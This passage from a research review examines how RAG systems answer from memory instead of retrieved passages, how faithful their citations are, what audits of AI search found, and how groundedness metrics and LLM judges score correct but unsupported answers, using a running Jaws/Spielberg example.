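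Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested for answers from memory more directly. They applied Longpre and colleagues' substitution test to numbers, usually dates, that appeared in both the answer and the passages, and counted an answer as coming from memory if the model still gave the original number. For example, when they changed the founding date of the Seljuk Empire to 1866 throughout the passages, Qwen2.5-7B still answered 1037 and cited two of those passages.

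Across six open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims that could be classified came from memory. The rate was higher when the false date was less plausible. For Qwen2.5-7B, it was 4.6% when the date moved by two to five years and 16.3% when it moved by 120 to 200 years, partly because the model reasonably rejected impossible dates. In an earlier version, the researchers left the original value in passage titles and measured a rate of 18.7% for the same model, instead of 8.2%.

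The models added citations to answers from memory almost as often as to answers from the passages. For Llama-3.1-8B, 66 of 70 claims from memory had a citation, compared with 362 of 371 claims from the passages. Claims from memory made up 15.9% of all these claims and 15.4% of those with a citation, so a reader can infer almost nothing from a citation about whether a claim came from the passages.

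A reader who opened the cited passage on the Seljuks would notice that it gives 1866, but only because the researchers had edited it. The citation would have been correct with the original passage. Abbas and colleagues also tried to flag claims from memory automatically, but at best 45% of the flagged claims came from memory, so most warnings would have sent readers to check a sound citation.

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked inside Llama-3.1-8B for the cause. They ran each question once with a short document that answered it and once with an irrelevant one, then copied internal values from one run to the other and measured how strongly the model preferred to start a citation. The decision depended heavily on whether a name in the question, such as Uganda, also appeared in the document, and less on the model's internal state when it wrote the answer. Strengthening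 the components involved by 20% restored more than 90% of missing citations with almost no effect on the answers.

This suggests that the model can use separate processes to cite a document and to work out its answer, though the evidence comes from one small model and very short documents. Such a separation would also explain why a model might cite the *Jaws* page for "Cincinnati", since the page names the film in the question.

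### Audits of AI search

Auditors of AI search products usually measure whether cited pages support the text beside them, but seldom report results separately for true statements. *DeepTRACE* (2025), for example, reports citation accuracy of 40–80% for research agents that search the web, counting true and false statements together.

The closest thing to a measure for true answers comes from Oumi, a start-up that builds models for checking claims. It entered 4,326 SimpleQA questions into Google and examined the AI Overviews, the summaries that Google shows above its search results. *The New York Times* commissioned the analysis and first published the article that reports it, *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (*Miami Herald*, 2026). Accuracy rose from 85% in October 2025 to 91% in February 2026, after Google moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. But the share of correct answers whose links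 didn't completely support them also rose, from 37% to 56%.

The 56% overstates how often a citation fails to support the answer itself. Oumi judged correctness only on the question asked, but required support for every claim in the overview, so an overview could fail because of one unsupported side remark. Oumi found support for 67% of individual claims. If each claim independently had a 67% chance of being supported, only 45% of overviews with two claims would be fully supported, which is close to the share Oumi found among correct answers.

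Oumi also compared the overviews only with the extracts that Google's links point to, so the rest of a page may have contained the missing support. Its hand check of the support judgements covered only 25 accurate overviews, and the company has a commercial interest in showing that such checks are needed. Google objected that the benchmark contains errors, which would mainly affect the accuracy figures. It also objected that the benchmark doesn't reflect what people search for, which is a good reason not to apply the 56% to everyday searches.

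Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, audited AI Overviews on 3,611 health questions in September 2026. They estimate that the cited pages supported 56.7% of the 12,175 cited statements they could check (95% interval 45–69%), after correcting for a classifier that was stricter than their human coders. Factual claims with no citation made up 20.8% of all statements.

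They didn't judge whether each statement was true, but a language model graded the overviews against criteria written by physicians. Of the 861 overviews with a general criterion about factual errors, 93.4% passed, so many of the unsupported statements were probably true. But that criterion is lenient. When physicians had named a specific inaccurate or harmful claim to avoid, 22.2% of overviews included one.

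Overviews with better-supported statements were no more accurate or complete (correlation 0.01), and those with no citations scored about the same as the rest. Agnoli and colleagues suggest that Gemini may rely more on its memory than on the pages, or may write an answer first and look for citations afterwards. They say they would need to compare these answers with Gemini's answers without search to tell which explanation is right.

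These audits can't measure how often post-rationalisation happens. They miss every case where the model recalls "Berlin" and cites a page that supports it. They also count cases where the system took a true statement from one page and cited another, a citation error that doesn't involve memory.

### Whether a correct citation is enough

One reply is that readers need only a correct citation, because they can check it however the model produced the answer. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, point out that the same documents would support a statement whichever model produced it.

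Abbas and colleagues disagree, arguing that a page lacks "confirmatory power" if the claim it agrees with didn't come from it. This seems wrong when the reader opens the page. An employee who reads "25 days" in the firm's current handbook has learned the firm's policy, even if the model guessed the number and found the page afterwards. A page the model didn't use may even be a more independent check than one it copied. The reply therefore holds when the reader opens the page, the page states the fact clearly, and the reader has good reason to trust it.

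An exception arises when the model chose the page because it agreed with the answer the model remembered. Suppose a firm's files contain an old handbook that gives 25 days of leave and a new one that gives 28. A model that remembers 25 might look for a match and cite the old handbook. A reader who checked the citation would find the number there, even though it is out of date. A model that had worked from both handbooks could have noticed the difference.

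Citations help least when readers don't check them, and most readers don't. In a user study of several AI assistants, *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) found that participants hovered over or clicked on references less than 25% of the time on every system. ChatGPT had the highest rates, about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. Satisfaction was high even with systems whose references were less accurate.

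Readers who pay more attention may still not notice a bad citation. In Li and Aral's experiment, people who saw references spent more time on the first answer and clicked more, but showed no sign of noticing invalid links. Checking did help in the study by Ding and colleagues, where participants who checked random citations trusted the answer no more than one without citations (7.55 against 7.73, an insignificant difference). However, this comparison rests on only 193 checked questions.

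A reader who doesn't open the cited page can use the citation only as a sign that the statement is probably right. It was a poor sign in the health audit, where overviews with citations were no more accurate than those without. Faithful citations would be more useful to this reader, because a missing citation would then be a sign that the statement might come from memory.

Developers have a separate reason to care about faithfulness. Cohen-Wang and colleagues note that when a model misreads a page, finding the text that caused the error helps to correct it, and a search for text that supports the answer wouldn't find that passage. A correct citation can also hide the model's reliance on memory, as a plain accuracy score does.

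## Questions for which only part of the evidence was retrieved

An assistant that answers "Cincinnati" and cites the *Jaws* page has supported only half of its reasoning. For the other half, the model may have recalled Spielberg's birthplace, inferred it from something else on the page, or guessed.

### Recall, inference and guesswork

If the model recalled the birthplace, the fact was in its weights and the page only identified whose birthplace to look for. To infer it, the model would need a clue, such as a mention that Spielberg's parents were living in Cincinnati in the year of his birth. "Cincinnati" would then be a reasonable but uncertain answer, and the context would still be insufficient by Joren and colleagues' definition. If the page gives only his home state, Ohio, a model with no other information might guess one of the state's three largest cities and be right one time in three.

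Recall, inference and guessing all give the user the same word here, but they would do very differently on the next question. Recall works if the subject is famous enough, inference works only if the page has a clue, and guessing usually fails.

A model can also reach the correct answer through mistaken intermediate steps. Suppose the question asks for the country where the director of *Jaws* was born, and the search returns nothing that names the director. A model that confuses the director with Peter Benchley, who wrote the novel, would recall that Benchley was born in New York and answer "the United States". A grader that compares only final answers would give this full marks, although both recalled hops are about the wrong man.

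The chance of bridging a gap falls as more hops go missing. Suppose a model recalls a missing hop correctly with probability 0.8. With two missing hops, it completes the chain with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 if the two recalls are independent. They often aren't, because a model that knows one fact about a famous subject probably knows the next one too. If recall is certain for half of the questions and has probability 0.6 for the other half, the average is still 0.8, but the model completes

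½ × (1 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.6) = 0.68

of the chains. Knowing only the average of 0.8, one can say no more than that the figure lies between 0.6 and 0.8. The second hop also depends on the first, since a model that has the wrong director will look up the wrong person's birthplace, however well it knows Spielberg's. The second 0.8 therefore has to mean the chance of recalling the birthplace once the model has the right director.

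Wrong chains raise the score further, because some of them still end at the right answer. If a broken chain does so with probability g, the model's accuracy is 0.64 + 0.36g. When the answer is a city, g is close to 0. When it is a country, g might be 0.5, because many film-makers share the same country, and accuracy would be 0.82. That is higher than the model's chance of recalling a single hop, so accuracy on such questions is a poor measure of how often the model correctly filled the gap in the evidence.

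### Right answers with hops missing

Searches miss the evidence for later hops much more often than for early ones. *Diagnosing the Fact-Grounding Gap in Multi-Hop Question Answering* judged each hop of 2,417 MuSiQue questions separately and found that the retrieved passages answered 68.5% of first hops, 43.7% of second hops and 18.5% of fourth hops. This makes sense because a question about the director of *Jaws* contains the word "Jaws" but not "Spielberg". The hop a model has to supply from memory is therefore often the last one, which is the answer.

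In *π-CoT*, Wan, Gong and colleagues (2025) scored ordinary RAG separately by how much of the evidence the search had found. They compared it with their own method, which uses Prolog, a logic programming language, to split a question into single-hop questions and then searches for each. They tested both on 500 questions from each of three benchmarks, using Llama-3.3-70B. The table gives the F1 scores of ordinary RAG, out of 100. F1 gives partial credit for an answer that shares words with the reference.

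| Benchmark | All annotated pages found | Some found | None found |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 64.2 | 48.9 | 31.4 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 59.6 | 36.5 | 16.2 |
| MuSiQue | 33.7 | 19.4 | 11.2 |

The last column is an imperfect measure of memory. Wan and colleagues grouped the questions by what their own method had found, but ordinary RAG searched separately and may have found more or less. They also point out that the annotations are incomplete. Their method gave exactly the right answer to 25 of the 2WikiMultiHopQA questions for which it had found no annotated page, and for 24 of these the answer appeared in another page it had retrieved.

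Memory could still account for scores of this size. In *Hi-Q* (2026), GPT-4o-mini, a small model, answered the same three benchmarks with no documents and scored 39.7 on HotpotQA, 28.8 on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 21.7 on MuSiQue. When Wan and colleagues gave Llama only the question, it scored much lower, at 24.1, 1.0 and 4.2, but their prompt still told it to answer from the provided context. They conclude that 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue are hard to answer from memory. GPT-4o-mini's 28.8 on 2WikiMultiHopQA suggests, however, that Llama's 1.0 was due more to the instruction than to a lack of knowledge.

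*From Crawled to Published* (2025), a proposal for how publishers could serve pages to AI systems, breaks down 34 correct answers for which the search had missed some annotated hops. In 26 of them, the answer was in the retrieved text and the model seems to have reached it by a shortcut. For example, one question was which film stars Rose McGowan and features the daughter of a character called Earl McGraw. The system correctly answered *Planet Terror* with one of three hops retrieved, presumably by matching the actress to a film and ignoring the clue about the daughter. In the other 8, the answer was not in the retrieved text, so the model must have recalled or guessed it. For example, the system correctly named Michael Redgrave as the narrator of a 26-episode series, identified only through a British national museum, with none of the four hops retrieved.

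Wan and colleagues cite two 2019 studies of such shortcuts, one by Min and colleagues and one by Chen and Durrett, which found that many HotpotQA questions don't require joining facts. Counting every right answer with a missing hop as memory fallback will therefore overcount, and the breakdown of those 34 answers suggests the overcount could be about fourfold. The sample is small, though, and finding the answer in the retrieved text doesn't prove that the model took it from there.

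The best data on partly retrieved evidence come from chemistry. Astaraki, Arshi Saloot and colleagues (2026), in *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence*, gave eleven models 1,186 questions of one to four hops and let them search up to five times. They excluded every question that a model could answer closed-book. On the rest, the models were right 77.9% of the time when the searches had touched on every hop and 49.2% when they had missed at least one.

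The models answered about half of these questions correctly, although they could not answer them from memory alone and the search had missed part of the chain. They may have recalled a single missing hop, inferred the answer, used a shortcut or guessed. The researchers counted a hop as missed when no retrieved text mentioned its key entity or relation, so a model could rarely have read the missing fact in the documents. Questions with missed hops are probably also harder, which would account for part of the 28.7-point gap.

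The models differed widely. With a hop missing, Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost only 14.7 points and Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost 41.7. Astaraki and colleagues attribute the smaller losses to strong memory, but they suggest that a firm working with private files should generally prefer models that stick to what the search returned, even if those models lose more when a hop is missing. That is good advice for the question about leave, but following it on the *Jaws* question would deprive the user of a right answer.

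### Whether models notice the gap

A model needs to notice that evidence is missing to decide sensibly whether to answer or search again. In *IterCOMP*, Yun and Kim (2026) tested whether models notice this, using 400 MuSiQue questions at each length from two to four hops. They wrote out the chain behind each question as short questions with answers, gave a model either the whole chain or only its first part, and asked whether this was enough to answer the original question. GPT-4o recognised partial chains as insufficient in 95.5% of cases for two-hop questions, 98.3% for three hops and 99.5% for four.

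These figures overstate how well GPT-4o judges whether evidence is sufficient, because it tended to call any evidence insufficient. When given the whole chain, it called the evidence sufficient only 74.0% of the time, and only 67.8% at four hops. A model that always replied "insufficient" would have scored 100% on partial evidence and 0% on complete evidence. GPT-4o's average score across the two conditions is about 86%.

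The same model behaves differently when asked for an answer. In Joren and colleagues' test, GPT-4o correctly answered 61.4% of the MuSiQue questions whose context was insufficient, so it must have attempted at least that many. The two tests are not strictly comparable, because Yun and Kim's chains were a few lines long, which made a missing link easy to spot, whereas Joren and colleagues supplied 20 text snippets. But what the researchers asked for probably matters too. A model can recognise that a page lacks Spielberg's birthplace and still give it, because it was asked for the birthplace.

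To separate the two explanations, researchers can keep the text fixed and change only the request. MuSiQue's questions are suitable for this. *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (2025) describes how researchers made unanswerable versions by replacing one or more of the necessary paragraphs with the most similar wrong ones. One of the paper's prompts only asks for an answer, and the other also tells the model to reply "unanswerable" if the passage doesn't contain it. Under the second prompt, answering an unanswerable question from memory counts as an error even if the answer is true.

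Even an explicit instruction to check the evidence doesn't work on every model. Astaraki and colleagues required one search and told the models to keep searching until they had evidence for the answer. Among the multi-hop questions that each model could already answer closed-book, GPT-5 stopped after the first search with a hop still missing on 124 of 390 (31.8%), while Claude 3.7 Sonnet never did so on its 305. Stopping early could be defended on these questions because it saves a search when the model knows the answer. But the models also stopped early on questions that they could not answer closed-book, GPT-5 most of all on those with three or four hops. Across all eleven models, accuracy in these cases was 61.5%, against 74.2% when a model stopped at the right time.

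### Naming the missing fact and searching again

The obvious response to a missing hop is to search for it. *S2G-RAG* (Li, Zou and colleagues, 2026) gives an example very close to the *Jaws* question: in which country was the director of *Home Alone* born? A first search may show that Chris Columbus directed the film but not where he was born. Searching again with the same question tends to return more pages about the film.

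Their system therefore has a small model, the judge, that reads the question and the evidence so far and decides whether the evidence is enough. The judge is not allowed to use its own knowledge. If the evidence is insufficient, it fills in a short form that names the kind of gap, the entity and the missing attribute. For the *Jaws* page, the entity would be "Steven Spielberg" and the attribute "birthplace". The system adds these words to the original question, searches again, and keeps only the useful sentences from the new pages. It repeats this up to four times, and then a separate model writes the answer.

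On HotpotQA, with Llama-3-8B writing the answers, Li and colleagues' method got 43.3% exactly right, compared with 32.7% for SIM-RAG, the best earlier method in the same set-up. The method uses a judge to identify what evidence is missing, and without the judge the figure was 27.5%. Li and colleagues trained the judge on labels from GPT-4o-mini, but an untrained judge filling in the same form still reached 39.2%, so most of the gain comes from asking explicitly what is missing. The whole process took about 1.6 seconds per question, compared with 0.4 for a single search.

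The judge tends to be too cautious. On HotpotQA it wrongly declared the evidence sufficient in 6.4% of cases and wrongly declared it insufficient in 31.6%, much like GPT-4o in Yun and Kim's test. (The standard was whether the system had found every annotated page, so in some of these cases another page may have held the fact.) An unnecessary search takes time and brings in distracting text, but it doesn't produce an unsupported answer. *Knowing What's Missing* (2025) offers a partial remedy, in which a model first identifies what seems to be missing and then checks that conclusion against the text. The check corrected up to 37% of the first step's errors, depending on the dataset.

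S2G-RAG still allows the model to answer from memory. If four searches fail to find the missing fact, the system generates an answer anyway, and the model that writes it isn't forbidden to use its own knowledge. Correct answers from memory receive full credit. Llama-3-8B answered 20.6% of the HotpotQA questions correctly with no documents, so an unknown part of the 43.3% may still come from memory.

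Other researchers train a model to find the missing fact. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Retrieve Missing Evidence for Long-Term Memory QA*, work on questions about a user's past conversations, which a system stores as text. They reward a small model for each search that turns up new evidence. On one benchmark, later rounds of searching raised the share of the necessary evidence found from 55.5% to 80.5%. For the *Jaws* question, such a system would learn to search for Spielberg after finding his name.

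Searching again helps only if a searchable document contains the fact, so it can't help an employee whose firm never wrote down its leave allowance. *Diagnosing the Fact-Grounding Gap in Multi-Hop Question Answering* found that the search missed the annotated paragraph about as often as it returned that paragraph without the needed fact. In the second case, another search succeeds only if a different document contains the fact. In Wan and colleagues' tests, a single search found no annotated page for 120 to 279 of the 500 questions, depending on the benchmark, and searching separately for each hop recovered at least one annotated page for only 23–32% of these.

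Finding the evidence doesn't guarantee a right answer either. *Beyond Retrieval Failure* (2026) kept the search engine fixed and guided searches by tracking what the model still needed to find. This recovered much of the missing evidence, but accuracy rose by less because the model more often answered too early or abstained. Similarly, in chemistry, Astaraki and colleagues found that the retrieved text contained the right entity or claim for 87.3% of wrong answers. Repeated searching also made the models get wrong an average of 6.7% of the questions they had answered correctly from memory.

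Overall, though, the models in their study answered 80.9% of the questions correctly when they searched in steps, compared with 37.2% with no documents and 69.1% when given every necessary paragraph at once. Part of the gain over supplying the paragraphs came from having more room to reason, because three models that reasoned step by step over the supplied paragraphs came within about four points of the searching versions.

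### Rewarding supported steps

Search alone can't stop a model from filling gaps in the retrieved evidence. An alternative is to change what training rewards. If training rewards only the final answer, lucky guesses and flawed reasoning that reaches the correct answer get the same reward as sound reasoning, so the model learns to keep guessing and reasoning badly.

In *FaithRL*, Gui, Li and colleagues (2026) reward the steps as well as the answer. They trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, on a version of MuSiQue that mixes answerable and unanswerable questions. They also tested the models on HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, where they made questions unanswerable by removing exactly one necessary document. The *Jaws* question would be one of these, so the only correct response would be "I don't know", and "Cincinnati" would count as a hallucination.

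The reward depends on the model's performance before training. If x₀ is the share of questions it got right and y₀ the share on which it hallucinated, a right answer scores y₀, a hallucination scores −x₀, and an unnecessary refusal scores zero. Before training, Llama got 54.1% right on the MuSiQue test and hallucinated on 32.8%. At those rates, abstaining on the *Jaws* question would score 0.328 and answering "Cincinnati" would score −0.541. Sun and colleagues did the opposite in their training, rewarding answers that the model knew.

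A second model then checks whether the necessary evidence supports each step of the reasoning. When a response did better than the others in its group, training reinforces only the supported steps. When it did worse, training penalises only the unsupported steps, so a model that identified the director correctly from the evidence and then invented a birthplace is penalised only for the birthplace. The table gives average results over the three benchmarks. "Right" includes correct refusals. GRPO, the standard training method that FaithRL modifies, rewards only the outcome.

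| Training | Llama: right | Llama: hallucinated | Qwen: right | Qwen: hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.3% | 30.4% | 67.8% | 16.2% |
| GRPO | 80.7% | 16.1% | 82.8% | 14.4% |
| FaithRL | 84.3% | 9.8% | 82.4% | 7.3% |

During training, the share of Qwen's steps that the evidence supported rose from 51.4% to 82.5%. With GRPO, that share barely changed, although accuracy rose about as much. This is good evidence that rewarding correct answers doesn't teach a model to support them.

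Most of the drop in hallucinations came from the new reward, which punishes wrong outcomes more heavily. Adding only this reward to GRPO cut Qwen's hallucinations from 14.4% to 8.8%, while adding only the step check cut them to 12.0%. Either addition alone lowered the share of right answers, but the two together kept it at about the GRPO level. The method needs training questions with annotated evidence, which few firms have for their own files.

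The check compares each step with the evidence that the question requires, which by the paper's formal definition still includes the document that the researchers removed. A step that correctly recalled Spielberg's birthplace would therefore seem to pass, and only the final answer would be penalized. So "supported" in these figures means that a step agrees with the required evidence, though the model may have recalled the fact rather than read it in a retrieved document.

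### Whether one recalled link spoils the chain

Suppose the search returns Spielberg's biography instead, which gives Cincinnati as his birthplace but does not list his films. The model recalls that he directed *Jaws* and answers "Cincinnati". Nobody disputes the recalled fact, and most readers could supply it themselves, but because it came from memory, it is unclear whether the answer is grounded.

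Those who count a right answer from memory as a success would say it hardly matters that one link was recalled rather than retrieved. If the model recalls this link correctly 99 times in 100, this adds one error in a hundred answers. Reading and combining the documents is a much larger source of error, since the models in the chemistry study were wrong on 22% of the questions even when their searches had touched on every hop. Refusing to answer because of the recalled link would address only the smaller source of error.

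Defenders of strict grounding would say that the answer is not grounded, because the biography doesn't establish that its subject directed *Jaws*. They can add that a second search for the director of *Jaws* should find this fact within a second or two, because undisputed facts usually appear in many documents. This reply works well for web search but less well for a firm's files, which may not contain the law behind a phrase like "the statutory minimum" even if that law is undisputed.

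Under the disclosure view, the answer is only partly grounded, so the model should state that the birthplace comes from the biography and the link to *Jaws* from memory. This is easy for a two-hop question, but for a four-hop question with two recalled hops, the labels might become longer than the answer.

The strict side seems right about the word "grounded", because applying it to the whole chain would hide the one link that a reader can't check in the retrieved text. Exempting "undisputed" links wouldn't work, because the model would have to decide which of its recalled links qualify. A model that wrongly believes Peter Benchley directed *Jaws* may be as sure of that link as it is of a correct one.

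But an ungrounded answer can still be worth giving, and on this point the defenders of answering from memory have the better case, though their calculation depends on which link is missing. If the retrieved page is the biography, the user can read the city there, and only the recalled link to the film could be wrong. If it is the original *Jaws* page, the model recalls the city itself, and the user can't check it against the page. Both chains have one supported hop out of two, so a score that counts supported claims would be the same for both, although the second deserves another search much more than the first.

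## How groundedness metrics score right but unsupported answers

A *groundedness metric* usually measures the share of an answer's claims that the retrieved context supports. A language model splits the answer into claims, and a judge checks each one against the context. The judge can be an entailment model or a general language model with written instructions. Several tools call this score *faithfulness*, although it doesn't test whether the context caused the answer.

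Es, James and colleagues (2023), in *Ragas*, gave the calculation in its simplest form. If S is the set of statements in the answer and V is the set of those that the judge can infer from the context, the score is

F = |V| / |S|.

Suppose an assistant has the *Jaws* page and answers, "Steven Spielberg directed *Jaws*, and he was born in Cincinnati." The page supports only the first statement, so the answer scores 0.5 for faithfulness. It scores 1 for accuracy because the city matches the reference answer. If the assistant had named Cleveland instead, accuracy would fall to 0, but faithfulness would stay at 0.5 because Ragas computes it without a reference answer.

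The 0.5 also depends on how much else the assistant writes. If it answers only "Cincinnati", the tool extracts one statement and the score is 0. If it adds two more facts from the page to its original answer, three of four statements have support and the score is 0.75, although the page still doesn't support the city. If the page did give the birthplace, and the assistant added from memory that Spielberg was born in 1946, that answer would score 0.5 too, even though the page supports the part that the user asked for.

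Es and colleagues checked the metric on questions about 50 Wikipedia pages covering events from 2022 onwards. ChatGPT answered each question once with the page's introduction and once without it, and two people chose the more faithful answer. Ragas agreed with their choice 95% of the time, compared with 72% when ChatGPT rated each answer from 0 to 10. The researchers had picked events from after the model's training data ended, so the answers without the page were probably mostly wrong or evasive. The result is therefore good evidence that Ragas detects invented claims, but it hardly tests how Ragas scores correct answers from memory.

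### The same answer under different standards

According to *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), another testing tool, DeepEval, defines faithfulness differently, to mean that no claim contradicts the context. The *Jaws* page doesn't contradict "Cincinnati", so the answer would score 1. In that study's tests, answers written from retrieved documents scored 0.893 to 0.902, while answers written without documents scored 0.978 because there was nothing to contradict.

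The researchers recognise that the 0.978 is an artefact and recommend also measuring whether the answer addresses the question. That measure wouldn't catch an answer from memory, since "Cincinnati" does address the question. They also take the high scores with documents as a sign that their prompt, which told the model to use only the passages, suppressed hallucination. The scores are weak evidence for this because they ignore unsupported claims.

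In *Play Favorites* (2025), a study of bias in language-model judges, the prompt tells the judge to call an answer unfaithful only if it clearly contradicts the context or if the task implies that the answer must come from the context. Otherwise the model may use its own knowledge, "even if unverifiable". The judge therefore has to decide whether someone asking about *Jaws* wanted an answer from the documents only. Defenders of memory and defenders of strict grounding disagree on that same question.

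The *Jaws* answer fails Rashkin and colleagues' standard, because one unattributable part makes the whole reply fail. The standard is strict enough that many texts written by people also fail it. In a set of news articles, 87–99% of the summaries written by three programs met the standard, but only 54.1% of the highlights that journalists had written to go with the articles did. In a set of conversations based on Wikipedia, 15.6% of the human replies met it. The journalists' lower score may be partly because they know things that an article leaves out, so a low score can come from a well-informed writer as well as a careless one.

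An answer can also pass an attribution check without the model having used the source. When Rashkin and colleagues tested models that saw the question and the earlier conversation but not the document, 22–25% of the answers clear enough to judge were still attributable to the document.

FACTS Grounding has a similar all-or-nothing rule. According to *The FACTS Leaderboard*, a response counts as accurate only if the prompt supports every informative claim. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, which describes the first version, includes a judge prompt that sorts sentences into four groups: supported, unsupported, contradicted by the context, and needing no support, such as greetings and disclaimers. These labels separate claims that the context omits from claims that it contradicts, but the final score treats both as failures. If the assistant wrote "from memory, he was born in Cincinnati", the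 birthplace would still need support, even though the disclaimer would not.

FACTS Grounding also fails responses that don't address the request, so that vague answers can't score well. An honest response such as "the page doesn't give his birthplace" might fail this check. The benchmark largely avoids this problem because its writers paired each document with a request it can answer. It therefore measures how often models add claims of their own when the evidence is sufficient, but provides little information about what they do when it isn't.

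Song and colleagues' Trust-Score directly accounts for insufficient evidence. It averages three F1 scores, which measure how well a model refuses the right questions, answers correctly and cites supporting documents. It counts a question as answerable if the documents support at least one claim in the reference answer. The *Jaws* page doesn't support "Cincinnati", so the only right response is to refuse, and a model that answers can lose points on all three scores.

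An invented example shows the size of the penalty. Suppose the documents can answer 60 of 100 questions, and a model answers all 60 correctly with good citations. It also answers the other 40 from memory, citing one unhelpful page for each, and gets 30 right.

- On refusals, it scores 0 for the questions it should have refused and 0.75 for those it should have answered, an average of 0.375.
- On correctness, the 60 good answers are 60% of those it gave and 100% of those it should have given, so F1 is 0.75.
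- On citations, 60% are sound, so F1 is 0.6.

The first model's Trust-Score is about 0.58, while a model that refused the 40 questions would score 1. Plain accuracy ranks them the other way, with 90% for the first model and 60% for the one that refused. If the first model had got all 40 wrong, its Trust-Score would still be about 0.58.

The correctness part is more lenient when the documents cover some of the reference answer. It counts only the reference claims that the documents contain, so true claims added from memory don't affect it. An invented claim wouldn't affect it either, though it could lower the citation score. *Lessons from Training Grounded LLMs with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) uses the same formula, on the grounds that it rewards only answers that are accurate and present in the evidence.

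| Standard | Rule | Result for the *Jaws* answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ragas faithfulness | Share of statements that the context supports | 0.5 |
| DeepEval faithfulness | No claim may contradict the context | 1 |
| Rashkin and colleagues' attribution | The source must support the whole answer | Fail |
| FACTS Grounding | The prompt must support every informative claim | Fail |
| Trust-Score | Refuse if the documents support no reference claim | Error (should have refused) |

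Changing "Cincinnati" to "Cleveland" would not change any of these results.

### Separating true from false unsupported claims

Summarisation researchers argued over this distinction before RAG became common. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) notes that the field had no consensus on whether a summary may contain true facts that its source lacks. It accepts such additions if they improve the summary and are true given the document and background knowledge.

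Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, measured how often the details that summaries add are true. They labelled all 2,838 names, dates, numbers and similar items in 800 news summaries written by BART, an older model. In one summary, BART changed the article's "Mr Juncker" to "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker". The article gave neither his first name nor his title, but both were right.

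The article supported 67.7% of the items. Another 15.5% were unsupported but true, 14.8% were unsupported and not true, and the remaining 1.9% misused something in the article. About half of the unsupported items, 441 of 862, were true. If anything, this is a slight underestimate, because the researchers counted an item as not true when they found nothing online to confirm or refute it. The figure describes what one old model added to summaries, so it can't be applied to answers from a current assistant.

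They also tried to separate the two groups automatically. They estimated the probability of each item twice, once from the rest of the summary alone and once with the article as well, and expected the article to add little support for a false item. A classifier then compared the two probabilities with those of labelled examples. It distinguished true items from false ones with 91.0% accuracy, but that is only modestly better than always answering "true", which would have been right about 85% of the time.

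Cao and colleagues then used the classifier to train a summariser, penalising only the items the classifier judged false, whereas Song and colleagues' training also discourages true items.

### Judges that already know the answer

A groundedness score depends on its judge, and judges miss many unsupported claims. The first version of FACTS Grounding tested three models as judges on about 400 responses that people had already labelled. With a simple prompt asking whether the response was accurate to the evidence, GPT-4o passed 94% of the ungrounded responses. With a stricter prompt that told it to label each sentence, quote the evidence and avoid world knowledge "unless it is truly trivial", GPT-4o passed 32% of them, but it also failed 17% of the grounded responses, up from about 1%.

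The second version uses newer judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, which the researchers tested on 320 labelled responses. The reported precision and recall imply that 68 of the responses were ungrounded. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed 35 of these (51%) and GPT-5 passed 22 (32%). More than half of the responses that each judge failed were actually grounded.

These errors narrow the range of scores. The benchmark averages the two judges' scores, so at these error rates a model whose responses were all grounded would score about 78%, and one whose responses were all ungrounded would score about 42%. The best model in December 2025 scored 74.2%, but this is not a direct measure of the share of its responses that were grounded. Two models scored below 42%, so either the error rates vary between models or the check for unhelpful responses lowered those two scores.

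A judge's own memory may cause some of these errors. A judge that knows where Spielberg was born may pass "Cincinnati" because it is true, without noticing that the page doesn't mention it. The evidence comes from a related task, in which a judge compares an answer with a reference. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced reference answers with different ones and told judges to grade against the replacements. The judges often failed to do so, but the errors nearly disappeared when the replacement matched what the judge already believed. The judges therefore understood the task and were overriding references they thought were wrong.

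*Task Matters* (2025) reports a similar pattern. When GPT-4o and human graders disagreed, GPT-4o leaned towards its own knowledge. The researchers suspect that the problem may be worse in newer models. They also warn that forcing a model to follow its context more closely could make it easier to manipulate with instructions hidden in a document.

Neither study tested groundedness judges, so it isn't clear how much of their leniency comes from memory. If the effect carries over, it would matter most for right but unsupported answers. A judge would accept true additions and reject false ones, so the groundedness score would partly measure accuracy. Developers can easily check for this by giving the judge the same page with two replies, one naming Cincinnati and one naming Cleveland. A judge that uses only the page must give both the same verdict.

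Human raters also fill gaps in the evidence with what they already know. Two experts from Rashkin and colleagues' team rechecked 50 of the question-answering examples and agreed with individual raters' attribution verdicts 78% of the time, while the raters agreed with each other 89% of the time. Most of the disagreements arose where the text was ambiguous, and the raters were usually more lenient. In one example, the answer said that John Mayer had created a charity, but the document said only that "mayer" had. The raters accepted the answer and the experts didn't. Rashkin and colleagues suggest that some readers know enough about John Mayer to be sure that the document means him.

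A written exemption for common knowledge doesn't settle such cases, because judges still have to decide what is "truly trivial". Far more people know that Spielberg directed *Jaws* than know where he was born. A judge model can probably recall both facts equally well, so it is a poor guide to what a reader would find trivial.

### Rankings that depend on the rule

Models rank very differently on memory and groundedness. *The FACTS Leaderboard* reports both scores for 15 models from 2025, five of which are in the table. FACTS Parametric tests memory by asking questions without documents, and FACTS Grounding is the test described above.

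| Model | Parametric | Grounding |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 69.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.2% | 74.2% |
| o3 | 57.1% | 36.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.7% | 69.9% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 30.6% | 62.1% |

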